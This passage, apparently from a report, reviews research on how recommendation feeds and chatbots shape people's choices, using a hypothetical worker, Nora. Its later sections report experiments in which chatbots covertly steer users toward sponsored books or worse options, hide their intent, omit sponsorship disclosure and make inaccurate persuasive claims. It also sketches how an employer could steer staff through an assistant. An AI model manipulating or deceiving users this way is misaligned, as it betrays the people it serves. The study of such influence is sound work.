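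Barlacchi and colleagues used records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners to simulate two years of further choices, retraining the recommenders each month. They varied the share of choices that came from recommendations, from none to all. After two years, listeners who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly across artists. On Amazon this effect was mild, but total purchases became more concentrated on popular items. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports a similar concentration in online retail, though whether shoppers became more alike depended on the recommender.

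When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each group over time, individual diversity fell steadily at every level of reliance on recommendations. They conclude that the feedback loop narrows what people consume. This is doubtful as a claim about recommenders, because diversity also fell when the simulated people took no recommendations at all. The simulation assumes that people draw 40 percent of the options they consider from their own past choices, which might produce the decline on its own. The diversity measure also tracks how evenly people spread their choices, not how many different things they choose, so a listener who plays three artists equally often scores as highly diverse.

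### Losses that last and losses that reverse

In all these models, a small effect can add up over many rounds. The total depends on whether people can recover what they lose. Suppose that each month, 2 percent of the workers who could still become nurses lose that option for good. After 60 months, about 30 percent of the original group (0.98⁶⁰) still have it.

Now suppose that 10 percent of those without the option regain it each month, perhaps because a friend mentions the course. If L is the share without it, the share a month later is

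L + 0.02(1 − L) − 0.10L

The share stops changing when losses equal gains, at L = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17 percent. It gets very close to that level well within five years. The table uses invented rates to compare these cases with weaker and stronger pushes.

| Lose the option each month | Regain it each month | Without it after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 70% |
| 1% | 0% | 45% |
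| 2% | 2% | 46% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 4% | 10% | 29% |

Over five years, giving people a 2 percent chance each month of regaining a lost option does about as much good as halving the push. A 4 percent push with easy recovery leaves fewer people without the option than a 1 percent push with no recovery. The ability to reverse a loss can therefore matter as much as the strength of the push, and a study that measures only a nudge's immediate effect will miss whether people can recover.

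The calculation assumes that everyone faces the same risk every month, which is unlikely. If half the workers faced a 4 percent risk and the other half none, the average risk would still start at 2 percent, but only 46 percent would have lost the option permanently after five years. Temporary losses can also matter. Even with 10 percent recovery, about 70 percent of workers would lose the option at some point in the five years, and some of them could be without it in the month when the college takes applications.

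Some lost options are probably much easier to recover than others. A conversation at lunch can put nursing back in Nora's mind, and her bonus agreement ends on a known date. Renewing an expired qualification could take a year and a lot of money. If she no longer wants to be a nurse, she has no reason to look for a way back, so she may never recover the option even though nothing prevents her. She can't reopen a cancelled course by herself. A controller who wanted to keep staff for years might achieve more by making these losses hard to reverse than by making each message more persuasive.

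### How can anyone measure the options a person has?

The calculation treats an option as something a person either has or lacks. Comparing Nora's whole situation before and after two years with the assistant requires a way to measure a set of options, and the simplest is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible rules leave no alternative to counting:

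- Any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, doesn't change which menu offers more freedom.

A menu with only nursing and a menu with only claims processing offer equal freedom under the first rule. Adding self-employment to both keeps them equal under the third rule. Repeating such steps shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second rule then ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

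Pattanaik and Xu call counting options "naive". It ignores quality, so three jobs that Nora would hate count for more than two that she would love. It also ignores variety. If the assistant dropped nursing and added twelve nearly identical posts in the claims department, her count would rise by eleven. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, attributes these problems to the first rule. He weakens the other two and still arrives at counting, except that extra options may stop mattering above some number.

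Economists more often value a set of options by the best one in it. This takes quality into account but gives the other options no value. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, she would be just as well off if engineering were her only option as she would be if she could choose from a wide range of careers that included it.

Foster also describes a measure that considers several preferences a person might come to have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under all of those preferences. The measure often can't rank two menus, and somebody has to decide which future preferences count, but it suits Nora's case because it doesn't rely only on her current tastes. If she might want to be a nurse in five years, losing the course reduces her freedom even if the assistant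 has left her happy in insurance.

Variety has proved harder to measure. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) examined several ways to rank menus by how different their options are, without using preferences. In each case, he found that no ranking could satisfy all the conditions he set.

Counting options is close to how people use the word "freedom", though it may be a naive measure. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals available to two otherwise identical patients. Most ranked the menus' freedom by size, but gave more weight to quality when judging which menu was better overall. More than 80 percent at least once preferred the menu they considered freer even though they thought its best hospital was no better. They did so in 48 percent of the cases where such a conflict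 arose.

All these measures start from a list of options and assume that the person can take any of them. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) describes an objection from the philosopher Nicolas Côté about two people, Regina and Willy, who have the same options. Regina resists temptation easily, but Willy almost always gives in. Côté argues that Willy is less free because the options are less accessible to him. Nora could become less free in the same way if the assistant wore down her resolve whenever she came close to applying.

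Empowerment, a measure from information theory, starts from actions and their results instead of a list. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 for artificial agents. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's action, S is the state after a chosen period, and I is the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all ways of choosing among the actions. If Nora's four choices lead reliably to four different situations a year later, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the course closes, three outcomes remain and her empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If the course stays open but half of those who try it end up back in their old jobs, her empowerment is 1.70 bits, equivalent to 3.25 reliable outcomes.

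Empowerment therefore accounts for options becoming unreliable, which simple counting misses. It can also avoid counting the twelve claims posts as twelve separate options, since actions that lead to the same situation add nothing. But the result depends on how finely the analyst describes the situations, because twelve different desks could count as twelve outcomes. It also depends on the period considered, since Nora's two-year bonus agreement might restrict what she can do within one year but not within three. Like counting, empowerment does not measure how good the options are, so control over which of four disasters happens scores as highly as a choice among four good careers. It also includes actions that would never occur to Nora, unless the analyst leaves them out. And if the assistant had only taken away her wish to become a nurse, her empowerment would not change, because she could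 still become one.

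## What do recommendation feeds do to people's views and choices?

Field experiments on social media measure how real users respond to what they see, whereas researchers who simulate feedback loops have to assume those responses. Most of these experiments measure political opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about a decision like Nora's. But they show whether a few weeks with a different feed can change what people think, and whether the change is easy to undo.

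### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

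About a quarter of the participants, roughly 1,200 people, had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2 percent against 19.6) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the two groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average switcher was more conservative than about 55 percent of those who stayed.

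The other three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed, and those who switched it off did not move back to the left. Their index differed by only 0.02 standard deviations from people who kept the algorithm. This comparison included three times as many people, so the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching the algorithm on. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party allegiance or affective polarisation (hostility toward the opposing party), and a combined measure of the two changed by less than 0.01 standard deviations in either case.

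Gauthier and his colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3 percent more likely. Some users then followed the accounts they had discovered. By the end, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also found that if the switchers had gone back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already had.

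This explanation fits the data well, but nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off. The asymmetry comes from comparing two groups, so it may arise because people who had rejected the default feed react differently. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not change the result, but it could not account for personality. The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved.

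The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted this outcome. An algorithm designed only to increase engagement could have produced it, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. It is also unclear whether users lost any options. They gained accounts to follow and could unfollow them in seconds. The algorithmic feed showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations, but users could still look those posts up. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a feed can have lasting effects on people than that it narrows their options.

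### Why did Meta's experiments find no change in opinions?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 American election. In one experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved a random sample of users to chronological feeds. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The users who were moved spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly over three months.

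A second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. They saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions stayed the same. A third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), downranked everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among 23,377 participants, this cut the like-minded share of the feed from about 54 percent to 36 percent but had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

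These results conflict less with the X experiment than they first seem to. Each of Meta's experiments took something away from people who already used the algorithm, and on X, taking the algorithm away had no effect either. None introduced the algorithm to people who had been doing without it. Nyhan and his colleagues could also rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more across their eight measures, and introducing the algorithm on X had an effect of about that size.

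The study's timing may also have affected its results. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and his colleagues did not account for these changes, so for part of the study they were comparing the chronological feed with the modified algorithm rather than the usual one.

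The experiments may also have been too limited to detect the full effect. Each changed individual participants' feeds for about six weeks before the survey, while their friends and family used social media as before. Cunningham (2023) calculates that the experiments could rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. His rough guess is that the effect of social media on a whole country could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would detect. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, because the rise began about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 polarisation rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online.

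Meta's role is a less convincing reason for doubt. The company could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published. A bigger problem is that the product has changed since then. According to *The Missing Link*, only 17 percent of what people see on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram now comes from friends or accounts they follow. Switching off a feed of mostly strangers' posts might have quite different effects.

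More recent work on misinformation has also found little effect. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment that cut posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. Their beliefs about false claims, trust in the media and political attitudes did not measurably change, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large surveys with browsing records and found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Both results concern factual beliefs, whereas the X experiment mostly changed priorities and judgements, which may be easier to shift.

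### One-sided videos and hostile posts

A feed might also change opinions by showing people more and more of one side. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this with 8,883 people on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. Some participants were shown two recommendations from each side, while others were shown four of which three agreed with the video they had just watched.

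The recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations chose a mix of videos that was 12 percentage points less liberal, and liberals who got them chose a mix that was 6 points more liberal. Opinions hardly changed: most comparisons showed no significant shift, and the few significant ones were between 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and showed some viewers steadily more extreme ones, which also had no substantial effect on attitudes.

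Some participants could be persuaded, since moderates responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative. But the slanted and balanced versions differed by only one recommendation in four, and the average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group or effects from months of viewing, so the study could have missed a slow shift in preferences.

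Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that reranking a feed changed people's feelings. They ran their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, on X during the 2024 election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify hostile political posts, such as those expressing contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds.

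Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American attitudes took about three years to change by that much. However, the margins of error are wide enough that they almost include no effect. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this had faded by the final survey.

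A week of reranking changed feelings toward the other party, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. The most probable reason is that Piccardi's team targeted the posts most likely to have this effect and removed about 90 percent of them from view, whereas switching to X's algorithm changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment. About three-quarters of participants in the reranking experiment said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the reranking had no significant effect on how long people spent there or how often they shared posts. A controller who wanted to change feelings in this way might therefore face few complaints and lose little revenue.

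### Posts people react to but don't value

Platforms often defend their feeds by pointing out that people choose what to engage with. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what people engage with to what they say they care about. The researchers asked 715 American X users to rate the importance of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and calculated which of these posts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

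People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But their values correlated negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain the mismatch. Participants tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, yet code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user argues with a post, the algorithm may treat the reply as a sign of interest and find similar posts. The same thing could happen to Nora if her assistant counted every worried question about redundancies as a request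 for more news about them.

This loop remains a hypothesis, because the study was observational and its data on participants' own engagement came from just 149 people over 24 hours. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the reason for the partisan gap was unclear. X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue. The feed has probably changed since the study. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had cut recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude.

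Feeds can also rank posts by the values people choose. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that users could set their own weights for different values, and that the resulting feeds differed substantially from those based on engagement. Such feeds would give people more control but might not show them a wider range of posts. Epstein acknowledges in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that such a feed could merely echo its user's tastes.

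### Do recommendations narrow or widen what people consume?

Facebook users see a lot of content from like-minded sources, but much of this comes from their choice of friends and pages. Nyhan and colleagues found that in 2020 the median American user got 50 percent of their feed from like-minded sources and 15 percent from sources on the other side. About one in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites supplementary data from Guess and colleagues showing that Facebook's ranking reduced exposure to like-minded political content compared with a chronological feed.

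The evidence on YouTube is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Haroon and others that used 100,000 automated accounts to imitate viewers. That study concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users toward extreme content. A team led by Homa Hosseinmardi gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon adjusted. Liu and colleagues' own data showed that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a finding that only 0.4 percent of recommendations led to extremist channels, and attributes most extreme viewing to users' own demand. These findings all concern political extremity, but a person's viewing could also become narrower without becoming more extreme.

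Studies of music, podcasts and shopping give more direct evidence about the range of things people choose. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (David Holtz and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while others got the podcasts most popular with people of their age and sex. Personalisation increased podcast listening by about 29 percent. It also made each person's podcast listening about 11.5 percent less diverse, but increased diversity across all listeners by about 6 percent.

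These last two results are compatible. Suppose Spotify recommends the same three podcasts to two people, one each on comedy, news and crime. If it instead recommends three crime podcasts to one person and three football podcasts to the other, each gets a less varied selection, but together they get six different podcasts rather than three. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, by Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020), also found that people who relied more on recommendations listened to a narrower range of music, and that those whose listening became more diverse over time did so by relying on recommendations less. The study was observational, so its results may partly reflect the kind of person who uses recommendations.

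Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found the opposite in a randomised experiment at a large North American online retailer. Its "people who bought this also bought" recommendations helped individual shoppers explore more products, but similar shoppers explored the same ones, so total sales became more concentrated. Niche products sold more than before, but popular products gained more. This is close to what Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation predicted for Amazon.

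Whether a recommender narrows people's range therefore depends on how it works, what it replaces and whose range we measure. Spotify's personalised recommendations replaced a list of popular podcasts, while the retailer's did not replace any other recommendations. Neither experiment measured whether people had lost the ability to find other things or stopped thinking of them, so neither can show lasting narrowing.

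### Job advertisements that never appear

Someone who tires of crime podcasts can search for something else, but someone who never sees a job advertisement may not know to look for the job. Suppose a hospital pays a social media platform to advertise trainee nursing posts to every adult in Nora's town. The budget covers only some of those adults, so the platform decides who sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. If its software predicts that women are more likely to click on nursing jobs, Nora's male colleagues may never see the advertisement, although the hospital wanted to reach them too.

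For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook. They chose the same target audience for every job and let Facebook decide who in that audience would see each advertisement. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male for lumber jobs and 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs. The researchers also tried images so transparent that people saw only a blank space, though software could still read them. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was predicting interest from the image itself rather than from clicks.

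Price can also skew who sees an advertisement. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it equally at both sexes. More men than women saw it, even though women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a system that gets the most views for a given budget shows the advertisement to more men.

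Facebook has shown job advertisements to men and women in different proportions, even when the jobs required similar qualifications, so matching people with jobs they are qualified for does not explain the difference. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) paired advertisements for similar jobs whose current workforces differ, such as driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, a grocery service where most are women. On Facebook, the Domino's advertisement reached a higher proportion of men. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so it does not seem to be an unavoidable result of automated delivery.

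In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in the way Facebook showed job advertisements to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. The complaints relied on audits by the campaign group Global Witness, which bought advertisements and compared their audiences. Outside audits were needed because users cannot see which vacancies were shown to other people but not to them.

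These audits show that a commercial system can give one group less information about real opportunities than it gives another, without the advertiser asking for it. None of the audits tracked whether people missed jobs they would have taken, and some people will have heard about those jobs elsewhere.

### Does ranking change what people produce?

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking affects the people who post on a feed as well as those who read it. When ranking brings certain messages more attention, posters learn what spreads and produce more of it. Over time this changes what everyone can read, including people whose opinions no single post would change.

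The usual experiments can't detect how ranking changes what people post. Suppose ranking encourages politicians and activists to write more aggressively, so that hostile posts rise from 5 to 10 percent of all political posts. Researchers then move half their participants to a chronological feed. Both groups still read posts from the same pool, in which 10 percent are hostile. The experiment can measure how ranking affects which of those posts each group sees, but not the increase from 5 to 10 percent, because that increase affected both groups.

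*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about the experiment by Guess and colleagues. It also found that, compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm left readers feeling warmer toward their own political side and colder toward the other. Writers who want attention therefore have some reason to be divisive. The political scientist Munger argues that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

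There is some direct evidence that producers respond to how feeds rank posts. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published details of internal Facebook research on a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. Political parties in Europe had complained to the company about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted the party's posts from an even balance of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. This is one party's account of its own behaviour, and parties have other reasons to post negative content.

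A proper test would change the rewards for a whole community of writers and readers and compare it with similar communities left alone. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't include such a test. If the argument is right, switching to a chronological feed would give a reader only limited protection, because writers would still compete for attention in everyone else's feeds.

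## How far can a chatbot move a person's decision?

A chatbot, unlike a feed, can argue for one option, answer objections and play down the alternatives, in a conversation the user started in order to get help. Researchers have measured this influence in shopping, personal advice, writing and politics. A single conversation often has a far stronger effect than an ordinary nudge, but in politics, where researchers have followed people the longest, much of the effect fades.

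### A shopping assistant with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked. The software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the titles it showed. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

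One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the mildest version, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In the other three, it was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one of these three, participants were also warned in advance and the promoted titles were labelled "Sponsored". In another, the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent.

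| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot lists them first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
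| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference by itself. Nearly all the effect came from instructing the five models to persuade, and they were about equally persuasive.

The persuading models praised the sponsored book in almost every conversation and wrote 67 more words about it than about the others. But the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. This is a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics. They rarely made outright false claims. An assistant could steer Nora toward the claims department in the same way, without overselling it, by describing nursing in one dull sentence and mentioning the night shifts.

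Few people noticed the chatbot's bias toward sponsored books. Only 22.3 percent of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. When the model hid its intent, 14.6 percent reported bias. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who saw no bias scored zero, and most people did.

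Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less persuasive. Its effect fell from 41 to 21 percentage points above the 20 percent expected by chance, largely because the models praised and disparaged less. A controller using models like these would have to trade some persuasiveness for secrecy, but the covert version still changed the choice of about one person in five.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, since persuaded people valued their books as much as other participants did. That seems too strong, because well over half of every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had. The fall of 5 percentage points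 after participants learned the truth is larger than it sounds, since it amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Choosing a novel is very different from choosing a career. The trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (PNAS, September 2026) tested advice closer to the kind Nora wants. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and their colleagues gave 233 people three decisions each. Some were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others about emotions, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three worse ones, such as a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

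Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) compared three assistants in financial and emotional decisions. One was neutral. Another had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same instructions plus a set of established manipulation tactics. The assistants with secret instructions shifted preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

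In the financial decisions, most people still called their assistant helpful: 86.8 percent of those with the simpler misdirected assistant, 78.9 percent of those with the one that had added tactics, and 97.5 percent of those with the neutral one. If Nora's employer surveyed its staff, high satisfaction with the assistant would be weak evidence that its advice served them.

The added tactics did not reliably increase the effect, so a controller may need no expertise in psychology. The tactics may also have made people more suspicious. In the preprint's figures for financial decisions, 28.9 percent of people who used the assistant with added tactics said without being asked that it might have an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent of those who used the assistant without them. The groups were small, but this fits the trade-off between strength and secrecy in the book experiment.

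The choices were hypothetical, so participants couldn't lose money or friends by following bad advice. People might be more careful when they could. The assistants also had each participant's personality profile, which many real advisers would lack.

Both experiments ordered the models to steer people's choices. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when steering is only suggested, a practical question now that OpenAI has started putting advertisements in ChatGPT. They instructed 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants, and encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Simulated customers then asked for a recommendation between two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

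Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of customers whose details suggested they were wealthy and 49 percent of those whose details suggested they were poor. Although Claude 4.5 Opus usually did not recommend the more expensive flight, in a separate test of disclosure, 98 percent of the time it left out the fact that its recommendation was sponsored.

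Developers have released newer models since, so these rates may be out of date. The rates vary widely between models, which suggests that a model need not favour the sponsor. But an employer who wanted Nora to stay might only need to add one sentence to the assistant's instructions, saying that the company would like to fill its internal vacancies.

### Slanted suggestions in a word processor

Software can also influence people who haven't asked it for advice. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments with 2,582 people that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. The researchers built a writing program that offered to complete people's sentences, as many email programs do, but its suggestions favoured one side.

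In the first experiment, participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools while the program suggested phrases in favour of it. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale than those of people who had written unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a smaller effect. Opinions shifted even among the about 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced.

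In the second experiment, researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty, and again found that they shifted toward the program's side. Williams-Ceci does not know the cause. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the slanted arguments may come to mind more easily. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may not last. An assistant could influence Nora in the same way if it kept suggesting sentences about how much she values her present job while she drafted her application to the nursing college.

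### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The largest experiments are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In the average condition, agreement moved by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

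Personalisation added little, only 0.43 of a point on average and no more than one point with any method. Some models were given the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also been trained on details such as age and party. This result counts against Yeung's view that hypernudges are powerful partly because they fit the individual. But these models had only a short profile of each participant. None had two years of someone's questions about money and pensions, or could try different approaches months apart. In the book experiment, personal appeals did predict sponsored choices, though the researchers did not vary them at random.

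The amount of information mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Conditions with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive but less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods look like a by-product rather than a source of the persuasion, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

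*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The share of false claims that the people being persuaded read had almost no relation to whether they felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

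Chatbots can also change what people do. In the same study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. It also reports no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on actions. Nora's assistant might therefore keep her from applying without changing her opinion of nursing, or change her opinion without affecting whether she applies.

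### Do labels and warnings protect people?

Telling people about the influence did little to reduce it in two of these experiments. In the book study, the warning and labels together helped people identify the promoted books but did not significantly reduce how often they chose sponsored ones. In the writing study, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the change in opinion.

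Warnings have worked better in political conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, the warnings cut the change in opinion by about 48 percent. Also telling participants which way the chatbot would argue made no further difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told people that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, which cut persuasion by 28 percent.

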